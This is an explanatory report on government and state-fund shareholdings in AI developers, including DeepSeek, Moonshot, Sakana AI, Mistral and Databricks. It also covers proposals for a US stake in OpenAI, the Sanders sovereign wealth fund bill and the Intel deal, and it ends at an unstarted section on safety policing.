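Chinese companies have to register their shareholders, so journalists could look up who owned what when DeepSeek, the Hangzhou developer of some of the best-known open AI models, let investors in. 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) gives each shareholder's percentage after the latest change, in November 2026. Most of the new investors hold their shares through a partnership, and *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists what each of them put into it. The register does not show what rights come with the shares. The public depends on press reports for that, such as The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* on the first round and *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) on the second.

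State shareholdings in other developers are harder to establish. Sakana AI, a Tokyo startup, named its new investors but not their stakes. China Daily learned from its sources which state funds had bought into Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi chatbot.

| Developer | State investor | Date | Stake | Votes or board rights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | National AI Industry Investment Fund | June and October 2026 | 0.39% | Votes; board rights undisclosed | 川观新闻, The Decoder |
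| DeepSeek | China Mobile, China Telecom, CITIC Securities and other state-linked companies | October 2026 | About 4.6% together, through a partnership | No votes | Calculated from 杨; votes from 郑 |
| Moonshot AI | Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund, a fund under Shanghai Guosheng Group, China Mobile | First half of 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | China Daily |
| Sakana AI | In-Q-Tel | November 2025 | Undisclosed, but under 7.4% | Undisclosed | Sakana AI |
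| Mistral AI | Bpifrance, the French public investment bank | Since 2023 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Mistral's funding announcements |
| Databricks | In-Q-Tel | By 2016 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | The Intercept |

The table leaves out the Gulf sovereign funds, which own shares in several leading American developers, and Britain's Sovereign AI fund.

### DeepSeek's first outside money

DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026. The figures circulating in April were at least $300 million, at a valuation of $10 billion. By mid-June it had raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, at a valuation of more than $50 billion. Its founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, supplied about 20 billion yuan himself. The internet company Tencent put in about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion.

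These investors got unusually few rights for their money. They had to invest through a limited partnership, in which the limited partners supply the capital and share the gains while a general partner makes the decisions. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) reports that the general partner is a company 99% owned by Liang. Liang therefore decides how the partnership votes its DeepSeek shares. The investors also promised not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek goes public sooner. They did not expect board seats, according to *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (金融界, 2026).

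China's National AI Industry Investment Fund was the only exception. It bought its shares directly from DeepSeek, kept their voting rights and was exempt from the lock-up.

Nearly every account of these terms comes from one article in The Information, which relied on two unnamed people. Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* said the agency could not immediately verify the report. The register has since confirmed the structure. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reported that two new shareholders appeared on it in July: the investors' partnership with 8.52% and the AI fund with about 0.28%. The lock-up is a private contract, so nobody outside the deal can check it.

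### What the state fund paid

The Information put the AI fund's investment at 1 billion yuan, or about $150 million, which is 2% of the $7.4 billion round. That total includes 20 billion yuan from Liang himself, and the fund supplied about 3% of the roughly 31 billion yuan that came from outsiders. At the valuation given in Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026), $150 million corresponds to a 0.3% share of DeepSeek.

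郑 gives a slightly different sum, about 980 million yuan. The register allows a rough check, because each shareholder's part of the registered capital is public. (Registered capital is a nominal figure, far below what investors pay, but it determines their percentages.) In November the fund held 0.3925% of 19.92 million yuan, or about 78,200 yuan. About 32,200 of that was new, so after the first round the fund had held about 46,000 out of 16.45 million, or 0.279%. At a valuation of exactly 350 billion yuan, that stake would cost 978 million. It would cost a full billion at a valuation of 358 billion.

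Caixin reports a valuation of "more than 350 billion", which fits either figure. The billion is probably 980 million rounded up, and the difference doesn't affect how much power the fund has.

That valuation comes from company filings. Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker, had invested in DeepSeek through a private fund and had to tell its own shareholders. 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) put Korrun's indirect stake at 0.0114% and used its filing and another company's to calculate a valuation of 320 to 350 billion yuan. The public learned more from Korrun than from the AI fund, whose stake in DeepSeek was about 25 times as large.

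A larger state role had seemed likely while DeepSeek was still looking for investors. China Daily reported that China's state-backed semiconductor fund was in talks to lead the round. The AI fund, whose backers include the semiconductor fund, eventually bought a stake that was small even compared with the other investors' stakes, and Tencent paid ten times as much for its share.

### What changed in October

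DeepSeek started a second funding round almost immediately. In late July, Fan and Li (2026) reported for Bloomberg, in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, that the company had told prospective investors it was suspending the deal. A few days earlier, remarks widely attributed to Liang about AI competition between the United States and China had spread online. By October the round had resumed at twice its original size.

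| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Valuation afterwards | About 350 billion yuan | About 615.5 billion yuan |
| AI fund's payment | 0.98 to 1 billion yuan | About 1 billion yuan |
| AI fund's stake afterwards | 0.28% | 0.39% |
| State investors' part of the money | 2% | 27% |
| Votes for other investors | None | None |
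| Lock-up for other investors | Five years, or until a listing | Not reported |

The other investors again paid into a partnership that Liang controls, and the AI fund again bought directly. Without a new purchase, dilution would have cut the fund's stake from 0.28% to 0.23%. About 300 million yuan would have been enough to prevent that, and the fund spent more than three times as much.

The larger change was in who else bought. 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relays The Information's figures, reports that state investors supplied 27% of the money, up from 2%. In the list that 杨 published, China Mobile and the brokerage CITIC Securities each hold 7.65% of the new partnership. An entity linked to the insurer China Life holds 4.78%, China Telecom 2.87%, two funds connected with the investment bank CICC 1.91% between them, and a fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC 1.60%. Together these investors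 hold 26.5% of the partnership. Adding the AI fund's direct purchase brings the total to 27% of the round, which matches the reported figure.

The partnership owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, so these companies together have an economic interest of about 4.6%. With the AI fund's shares, the Chinese state and the companies linked to it have close to 5%. China Mobile alone has 1.3%, more than three times the AI fund's stake, but it has no vote. The true total is probably a little higher, because some state money came into the first round through other funds. Securities Times (证券时报) reports that several of the big state banks hold a very small stake through the National Green Development Fund.

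There is no public evidence that DeepSeek accepted more state money so that its funding round could resume after the July pause. Liang's alleged remarks were about a politically sensitive subject, and the timing is suggestive, but Fan and Li's sources described what DeepSeek told investors, not a request from officials. The size of the round also has an ordinary explanation. Over its four months, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, and DeepSeek wanted reserves in case the AI boom ended. A company that suddenly needs another 50 billion yuan will end up talking to state-owned enterprises because they have much of the money.

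State-owned buyers got no better treatment than other investors. 杨 reports that DeepSeek screened prospective investors, turned some away and gave those it accepted little information about itself. Investors who asked for better terms were mostly told that the terms were not negotiable. At least one state funder stayed out because its rules did not allow it to invest through this kind of partnership. The AI fund may have had a similar rule. If so, it holds shares directly because of how it has to hold state assets, not because it plans to steer the company. But such a rule does not apply to all state money, since China Mobile and the others invested through the partnership.

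### What the fund's vote is worth

The AI fund's 0.4% of the votes probably gives it no influence at DeepSeek's shareholders' meetings, because Liang seems to control the other 99.6%. He owns 25.6% of the company in his own name and controls the two investor partnerships, which together hold 24.3%. The largest shareholder, with 49.7%, is a third partnership, Ningbo Cheng'en. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts Liang's total interest, direct and indirect, at about 67.42%. His interest in the investor partnerships is tiny, so nearly 42 points of that must come through Ningbo Cheng'en, which would make him the owner of about 84% of it. He seems likely to decide how it votes as well.

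The fund could not have blocked major changes even if the private investors had kept their votes and sided with it. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes to change a company's articles, raise capital or merge, so blocking one of these steps takes more than a third. The outside investors from both rounds, including the fund, own a combined 24.7%.

The direct shareholding is more useful for what it lets the fund read. Chinese law entitles a shareholder in a limited company like DeepSeek to see the minutes of shareholders' meetings, the board's resolutions and the financial reports, and to ask to inspect the account books. Tencent, which has put in 20 billion yuan over the two rounds, is a partner in a partnership and not a shareholder in DeepSeek, so it lacks that direct claim. The fund paid a tenth as much and has it. (Whether it has ever used the right is not public.)

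The size of the stake alone does not show how much influence the Chinese state has, because very small holdings have given it considerable power before. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. No report mentions a board seat for the AI fund at DeepSeek, and the fund has an ordinary shareholder's vote, not the veto that comes with a golden share. But a contract could have added such a right without it appearing in the register.

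The state also has power over AI developers that doesn't depend on owning shares. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public needs clearance from the internet regulator, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations to support intelligence work. 刘 reports that DeepSeek plans to file for a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market by the end of 2026 and begin trading in 2027, which will require approval from the exchange and the securities regulator. DeepSeek has reportedly hired CITIC Securities, a state-owned brokerage that is also an investor in the company, to advise on the listing.

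The state already has these powers without owning shares, but it may have reasons to invest that don't require the fund to influence what DeepSeek builds. One is profit, since the fund's stake cost about 2 billion yuan and is worth about 2.4 billion at the October valuation. Another is endorsement. When a national fund is a shareholder, state-owned companies can see that the investment is politically safe. Several of them bought in the next round, which fits that explanation, though they may equally have invested because DeepSeek had by then shown that it could raise money at a valuation of 350 billion yuan. The fund might also prefer to see the accounts routinely rather than have to demand them.

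The stake seems to add very little to oversight of the technology. The published terms include nothing about safety evaluations. Access to model weights would be valuable to a state from most frontier developers, but it hardly matters here because DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models. A state shareholder could usefully learn what the company is training next and what its testers have found, but accounts and minutes would include that only by accident.

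The foreign governments that bar DeepSeek from official devices did so before the fund owned any shares. If the listing goes ahead, DeepSeek would have to publish a prospectus and then regular accounts, which would probably do more for transparency than the fund has. The listing would also release the first round's private investors from their five-year lock-up.

### State money in other Chinese developers

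DeepSeek could set its own terms because it had more willing investors than it wanted. Other Chinese developers have had to look harder for investors, and state funds have been investing in them for longer. In March 2025, Zhipu, which has since listed in Hong Kong, raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors that included funds owned by the city of Hangzhou. Local funds often want a company to open offices or build up a business in their area, a condition aimed more at jobs and tax revenue than at control of a model.

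Moonshot's new shareholders come from several levels of the state: a Beijing AI fund, a fund under a Shanghai state holding company, and China Mobile, which the central government owns. China Daily calls this one of the clearest signs that China's "national team" is backing a few chosen developers. China Mobile now has an interest in both Moonshot and its competitor DeepSeek. A private investor with holdings in two rivals would worry about appearing to pass information between them. China Mobile may have less to pass on, at least from DeepSeek, because DeepSeek tells its investors little.

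### In-Q-Tel in Tokyo

Sakana AI is a different case because a foreign state owns part of it. The company's Series B, announced in November 2025, raised $200 million (32 billion yen) at a post-money valuation of $2.7 billion, and the investors included In-Q-Tel.

Sakana has not published In-Q-Tel's stake, but it can be no more than 7.4% of the company, which is the total of all new shares in the round, and Sakana names 20 investors. If In-Q-Tel made its usual purchase of $250,000 to $500,000, it owns at most 0.02%. Even ten times that amount would have bought less than 0.2%. A holding this small brings no influence through votes, so any influence would depend on a contract for work or a board observer. Sakana mentions neither. In In-Q-Tel's early years, every purchase of shares came with an order for work. If that is still the practice, an American agency has probably requested work from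 Sakana.

Sakana, which does not describe itself as a frontier developer in the usual sense, chose to combine existing models rather than train another large one from scratch. It is also known for getting AI systems to improve their own code and for *The AI Scientist*, a system that carries out research from the hypothesis to the written paper. An intelligence agency could want any of these. Sakana also makes small, efficient models that run on a customer's own machines, which would particularly interest agencies that cannot send their data to an outside company.

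Sakana began with banks and brokers and says it is now expanding into defense, intelligence and manufacturing. It lists defense among the uses for the new money. The Japanese version of the announcement goes further than the English one, describing the defense and intelligence work as already under way and speeding up. It gives the example of a project with Japan's communications ministry on technology against false information online. The ministry selected the project in June 2025, five months before Sakana announced In-Q-Tel's investment.

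In-Q-Tel more likely found a company already moving toward security work, as it did with Palantir, than turned Sakana in that direction. The order of events supports this, though not conclusively, since the two sides may have been talking for months before the announcement. The customer in the example is also Japanese, and Japan's government has its own reasons to want a domestic supplier.

### An American agency's investor in Japan's national AI

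Sakana presents itself as a builder of "sovereign AI" for Japan, meaning AI that a country can adapt and run according to its own needs, but one of its investors, In-Q-Tel, works for American intelligence agencies. The English version of Sakana's announcement lists In-Q-Tel last among the investors, without a description. The Japanese version places it higher, next to the Australian bank Macquarie and Spain's Santander, and describes it as the US government's strategic investment body, without mentioning intelligence agencies. Several investors contributed comments on why they had bought shares, but In-Q-Tel did not.

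The Japanese companies in the round seem not to have minded In-Q-Tel's participation, assuming they knew about it. MUFG, Japan's largest banking group and an important Sakana customer, added to its earlier investment. Mitsubishi Electric and a subsidiary of Shikoku Electric Power bought shares for the first time. Their willingness to invest is some evidence of how Japanese business received In-Q-Tel, but little evidence of how the defense ministry or the public sees the matter. Sakana labels 12 of the 20 named investors as American and only six as Japanese, so an objection to foreign capital in a national AI company would apply to much more than In-Q-Tel.

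Sakana's idea of sovereignty also makes foreign shareholders easier to accept. The company argues that Japan should concentrate on post-training, which adapts an existing model to particular tasks and values, rather than try to match American and Chinese spending on computing. The model Sakana adapts may well have come from abroad. On this view, sovereignty means that the finished system suits Japan and that people in Japan can change it. Someone who thinks sovereignty requires Japanese ownership, or a model built from scratch in Japan, would find the company's claim weak with or without In-Q-Tel's investment.

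A harder problem would arise if Sakana did sensitive work for both governments. Japan and the United States are allies but do not share everything, so Japanese officials would reasonably want to know whether an American agency could learn what they had ordered. A shareholder might learn from its ordinary papers that a large defense contract existed, but not what it covered. A work program carries a different risk. The US government normally gets a license, so Sakana would have to keep any component it built for Japanese intelligence out of the American project. The parties could write this separation into their contracts, but Sakana has not said whether they did.

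### Mistral and Databricks

Europe's best-known AI developer with a state shareholder is Mistral AI, based in Paris. The shareholder is Bpifrance, which belongs to the French state and the Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial institution. Bpifrance joined Mistral's seed round in 2023 and was still among the investors in September 2025, when the company raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. Neither Bpifrance nor Mistral has published the size of the stake or any special rights attached to it.

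By contrast, the terms of the largest investment in that round are public. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, paid €1.3 billion for about 11% of Mistral and a seat on its strategic committee. As a listed company, ASML had to explain the purchase to its shareholders. Less is public about the French state's holding. The state is also a customer. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets its services use Mistral's models. Without the terms of the state's shareholding, outsiders can't judge whether one relationship affected the other.

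Databricks became a model developer long after In-Q-Tel invested. When The Intercept revealed the investment in 2016, the company sold data-processing tools. In 2024 it released DBRX, a general-purpose language model it had trained itself, with weights anyone could download. In-Q-Tel could not have bought its shares with that in mind, and by then later funding rounds had presumably diluted them to almost nothing, if it still had any. A state can become a part-owner of an AI developer without deciding to, because a company it backed years ago has changed its business. In-Q-Tel's large and partly undisclosed portfolio may contain other examples.

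## What would a US government stake in OpenAI consist of?

OpenAI has discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares, the Financial Times reported on July 2, 2026, citing two people familiar with the talks. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round, according to *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Tom's Hardware's article on the report. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants every leading American developer to put the same percentage into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

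The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reported that the two sides had set no terms, so outsiders don't know whether the shares would carry votes, whether the government would get a board seat or internal documents, or when it could sell. Votes would matter less than at most companies because, under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation appoints the directors. The 5% figure is also slightly ambiguous. If OpenAI issued new shares equal to 5% of its existing shares, the government would own 4.76% of the company, worth about $40.6 billion.

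### How the idea reached the president

Altman first pitched a government stake to the administration in early 2025, according to a CNBC report that Tom's Hardware cites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that gives a similar date. President Trump was already interested in public funds, and in February 2025 he signed an executive order calling for a national sovereign wealth fund. Leddy notes in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that Trump did not give AI as a reason for the fund.

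In April 2026, OpenAI publicly proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in a twelve-page paper called "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". The fund would give every citizen, including people who own no investments, a stake in the growth AI brings. It was one of many suggestions in the paper, along with higher capital gains taxes for top earners and trials of a four-day week, according to The Decoder. OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" on the web page that introduces the paper (*Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, 2026).

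Trump confirmed on June 5 that he was talking with the heads of the largest AI companies about the government acquiring "pieces" of them. NOTUS's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives About Acquiring ‘Pieces’* reports that the talks had gone on for more than a year. Trump said the public would become a partner in the companies, and that people would like AI better if they benefited from its success. Industry supporters of a fund had a small contribution in mind. Axios' *Trump* put the stakes under discussion at 1% to 5%, with Altman's figure at the top of that range.

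The proposed 5% stake became public six days after OpenAI had delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release it without approval. Anthropic had just spent most of June with two of its models switched off worldwide under export controls. Altman had raised the idea of offering the government shares more than a year before the delay, so it did not start as a response to the delay, but the delay may have given OpenAI a reason to pursue it. By the logic of Gans's model of equity as tribute, OpenAI's other owners would break even on a 5% gift if friendlier government treatment raised the company's value by 5.3%, from $852 billion to about $897 billion.

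By early December 2026, neither the government nor OpenAI had announced an agreement or published terms. OpenAI has confidentially filed for a stock market listing, which affects what a stake would be worth. If the government got its 5% first and OpenAI then sold new shares that made up a tenth of the enlarged total, the government's stake would fall to 4.5% unless its contract protected it from dilution.

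### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Altman's plan depends on other companies joining, but Tom's Hardware found no sign that Google, Meta or Anthropic would take part. A person familiar with the matter told NOTUS that Anthropic was not discussing equity with the administration, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported the same in early July.

Anthropic supports the broader idea of sharing AI's gains through ownership. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* notes that Anthropic has argued for "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens. Anthropic has also proposed a sovereign fund with stakes in AI. It could favor such a fund and still not want to negotiate its own contribution with an administration that was then deciding when Anthropic could sell its models.

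Google and Meta are publicly traded, so their directors would also have to explain to shareholders why giving away 5% of the company was good for them. OpenAI's directors would have to do the same after a listing. Better treatment from the government would be an awkward reason to put in writing. A law that imposed the same contribution on every company would spare directors from having to justify it.

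### The Sanders bill

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. The bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of large AI companies, payable in new shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more to the government, which would then hold half of the 200. The same rule would apply to each class of shares, so if a founder keeps control through shares with extra votes, the government would get as many of those as already exist.

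The government's half would never shrink, because each time the company issued new shares, including those it pays to employees, it would have to issue the government an equal number. Suppose the company with 200 shares wants to sell a new investor 10% of itself. It has to sell the investor 25 shares and give the government another 25, for a total of 250. The original private owners fall from 50% to 40%. In an ordinary round, the government would bear half of the dilution and the private owners would keep 45%. Private owners would therefore lose twice as many percentage points in each round, which is a serious problem when developers raise money as often as these do.

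The tax would cover developers that trained a model with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as in the EU's AI Act, as well as any business with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centers, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. Companies that also do other things would have to split off their AI business within 90 days, so that the public owned half of that part only. It is hard to see how Google would be divided, because so many of its products use AI.

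A seven-member commission inside the Treasury Department would hold the voting rights. The president would appoint the members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four members could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Members could not own shares in AI companies, and nobody who had worked for a covered company in the previous two years could join. The commission would publish all its votes at least quarterly.

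The commission would also elect as many directors as its shares allowed, probably about half of each board. These directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even where that hurt the company's profits, and shareholders could not sue them for it. This would settle the conflict that civil servants on boards ordinarily face between their duty to the company and the government's wishes. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a shareholder majority, but could not pass one if all the other shareholders voted against it.

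*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion and promises each American more than $1,000 a year from a 5% payout. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. But the bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. A company pays the same dividend on every share of a class, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in total for the fund to receive $350 billion. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. Some of the other companies, especially chipmakers, are very profitable, but $1,000 a year looks optimistic as a starting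 figure.

When Sanders published the bill's text, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. If the bill doesn't pass before that Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

The bill overstates industry support by listing OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of an AI fund. OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed public funds, but not a 50% tax with votes and board seats. Musk is quoted as calling for "universal HIGH INCOME via checks", which would not require the public to own anything.

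### What the government got at Intel

The Intel deal of August 2025 is the closest thing Washington has to a standard contract. The government bought 9.9% of Intel at $20.47 a share, using $8.9 billion in grants it already owed the company, mostly under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. In WBHM's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says*, Lutnick said the money "was already committed under the Biden administration" and that the government would now get equity in return.

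The government's Intel shares carry votes, which it has to cast with Intel's board in most cases, although Lutnick also said the stake would carry no voting or governance rights. On these terms, even a "passive" government stake can strengthen whoever already runs the company. If other shareholders want to defeat the board on a question that needs a majority of all shares, the board starts with the government's 9.9%, so its opponents need about 55.5% of the rest.

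Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by early July 2026, within a year of the government taking its stake, according to Axios. That would make the stake worth more than $40 billion, about as much as 5% of OpenAI. Chip stocks as a whole also rallied in that time, so the gain is weak evidence of whether the government is a useful shareholder.

| | OpenAI's proposal | Sanders's bill | Intel deal |
|---|---|---|---|
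| Stake | 5% | 50% of each class of shares | 9.9% |
| Companies | Leading US developers that agree | All large AI companies | Intel |
| Government pays | Nothing | Nothing | $8.9 billion in grants already awarded |
| Votes | Not set | Cast by a commission and published | Cast with Intel's board, with limited exceptions |
| Board seats | Not set | As many as the shares can elect | None |
| Use of the gains | Payments to citizens | Payments to citizens, health care, housing and other needs | No payments to citizens |

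### Forty-one companies, and perhaps Nvidia

The federal government held stakes in 41 companies on December 1, 2026, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In June, Lichtenberg cited a Cato Institute estimate of roughly 20. The counts measure different things, so the number probably did not double in six months. Hillman counted 37 deals, not companies, through the end of July. Cato includes warrants and golden shares. Some announcements are only letters of intent. Stoll's *Trump Admin Eyes Government Stakes In 7 More Companies* describes such letters with seven firms in the AI supply chain, including the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. Those deals would have brought the total to 30 once both sides had negotiated final terms.

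Nvidia, whose chips train most large AI models, may be next. CBS News cites a report that Trump has raised the idea of investing in it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a stake in August 2025, days after the Intel deal, saying "I don't think Nvidia needs financial support" (Quartz, *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal*). Nvidia needs support no more now than it did then, so the government would need a different reason to invest, presumably profit or influence. At the valuation of roughly $5 trillion that Fortune (2026) gave in June, a 1% stake would cost $50 billion, well above the $27.6 billion that Hillman counted for all 37 deals together.

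The US government already collects money from Nvidia without owning shares in it. Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for export licenses. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* notes that such an arrangement can earn the government a profit much as shares do. But the arrangement gives the government no votes, and the income stops if the sales stop.

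### Does it need an act of Congress?

Most reports say, with varying confidence, that a government stake in OpenAI would require a new law. The Financial Times wrote that a deal might need one, while Axios and NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) call it likely. The administration can't repeat the method it used at Intel, where it relied on the CHIPS Act and money that Congress had set aside for chipmakers. No such law covers AI developers, and OpenAI has no unpaid federal grant of that size to convert into shares.

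The gift and the fund raise separate legal questions. A department might find existing authority to accept donated property, which would let the government hold OpenAI shares without a new law. But once dividends from a fund reached the Treasury, Congress would have to approve paying them out to citizens, because the Constitution forbids spending from the Treasury without an appropriation made by law. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted by Leddy, makes a similar point about Trump's 2025 order: "no formal fund exists, and one cannot be created by executive order."

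Giving the shares to households instead of the government might avoid part of the problem. Axios mentions putting them into Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. The government would then not be a shareholder, so most of the worries about its conduct as an owner would disappear, but the public would not have a single voice as a shareholder.

A deal would be quicker without Congress, but the next president could sell the shares or change how the government votes them, and nothing would oblige the administration to publish the deal's terms. An act of Congress could set rules for all three, though Congress might also choose terms that Altman would like much less than his own.

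### A dividend fund is not another In-Q-Tel

A fund like Alaska's and an intelligence venture arm both buy or hold shares for the state, but for different reasons. In-Q-Tel buys shares as part of getting a product into an agency, and would have little reason to hold them otherwise. A dividend fund holds shares to receive part of the money the company makes. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about 85,000 times $500,000, the top of In-Q-Tel's usual range for share purchases.

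In-Q-Tel needs more access to a company than a dividend fund would. It examines the company's technology before investing, then pays the company's engineers to adapt the product. A dividend fund could rely on published accounts. If the OpenAI terms included a board observer or a right to technical documents, that would suggest someone in the government wanted the stake for more than the dividends.

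The cases of Palantir, Dataminr and the frontier developers suggest that a passive 5% stake would do little to push OpenAI toward military work. Contracts pushed those companies toward it, and OpenAI already has such contracts. In-Q-Tel was also valuable as a source of introductions, but OpenAI doesn't need an introduction to the Pentagon.

Two other lessons do apply. The first is that the rights attached to OpenAI's gift matter more than its size, since a 1% stake in ByteDance's Chinese subsidiary came with one of three board seats. The second is that the terms of a stake can stay private even when the stake itself is public. A fund that pays dividends to everyone would be hard to keep secret, whereas In-Q-Tel can leave a company off its list of investments, but the government could still withhold the contract that sets out its rights and duties. The public knows how the government must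 vote its Intel shares because Intel announced the terms.

### What the public would gain

Altman, Trump and Sanders all argue that the public should share in AI's profits. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* gives the economic reasoning: if machines do more of the work, income will increasingly go to those who "own the robots", and people who live on wages will fall behind unless they own some too. Sanders also argues that the public is owed a return because AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge.

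DeHaven rejects the comparison with Alaska and Norway because those governments already owned or controlled the oil whose revenue they invested. No government owned the books and websites used to train AI models. Sanders would answer that their authors owned them and that nobody paid those authors. That is a good argument for compensating authors, but it less clearly justifies public ownership of half of a robotics company that may not have trained on any books.

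The payouts in Altman's version would also be small. If a 5% stake in OpenAI paid out 5% of its value each year, it would yield about $2.1 billion, or $6 per American. Even if every company in Sanders's $14 trillion estimate gave 5%, the payout would be around $100 per person, and Altman has proposed including only the leading developers. The stakes would have to grow enormously before anyone could live on the payouts, although the fund's supporters expect AI to produce that growth.

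A tax could raise similar amounts. The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits. If OpenAI distributed the remaining 79% to shareholders, a 5% stake would bring in as much as a tax increase of about four percentage points. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, wrote on X, "JUST. TAX. THEM." Shares have an advantage over a profit tax because they gain value before a company makes any profit, and a fund could sell some of them. The Treasury would also pay nothing for the shares under either plan, so the public couldn't lose money as it did on General Motors.

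Only Sanders's plan would give the public a say in OpenAI's decisions. A commission with half the votes could delay a dangerous project or protect workers, and publishing its votes would let people see what it did. A 5% stake on terms like Intel's would leave every decision with the people who make it now. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, doubts that government ownership would achieve much, and told Fortune he expects the country to benefit broadly without it.

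### Favor, bailouts and rivals

An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to win over the administration. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, expects companies and the government to trade favors, with companies using the government's directors to lobby for rules that keep out competitors or for preferential access to contracts. It was writing about Sanders's bill, and some of its worries depend on board seats that Altman hasn't offered. But even without a government director, a company could remind a president that the public owns 5% of it. The most serious effect could be on safety rules, since the government would profit from releases it is supposed to be able to stop.

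David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, who stayed on as a White House adviser, objects from a libertarian position. He warned that nationalizing AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could end in a Chinese-style social credit system. His objection is much stronger against a 50% stake with votes than against a 5% stake without them. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that he is also concerned about what Democrats might do with such stakes once they hold power. Supporters of a Democratic fund could have the same worry about Republicans. The bill lets one party hold at most four of the seven commissioner seats, which only partly addresses that worry because four is still a majority. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has told other technology executives that supporters of nationalization have the momentum.

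No public money goes to the company in a gift of shares, so Lichtenberg's phrase for a stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars, "a bailout in a blazer", does not fit. But the gift could make a later bailout more likely. If OpenAI ran short of cash after every household had been promised a dividend from it, a president would find it harder to let the company fail. Lenders who expected a rescue might charge OpenAI less interest today, which would be a subsidy even if the rescue never came. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still use other money. The pressure to do so would be greater than under Altman's plan, because the public would own half of every large AI company.

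Rivals could lose out even without a bailout. David Sherman of io.net, a decentralized cloud network that competes for some of the same customers, told Axios that a stake in one developer would amount to "a government stamp of approval". A business choosing between two models might take the one it thinks Washington will protect. If every leading developer contributed, as Altman insists, none would have that advantage over the others, but the government would then have an interest in all of them. American Action Forum points to the federal ban on one person serving as a director of two competing companies, which is meant to stop rivals from coordinating. Sanders's bill forbids the commission to coordinate the companies, but the forum asks how anyone would enforce this when all the government's directors have the same instructions. A startup outside the fund would compete with companies whose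 profits go partly to the public, and would have to seek contracts from the same government.

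## Can a government police the safety of a company it partly owns?

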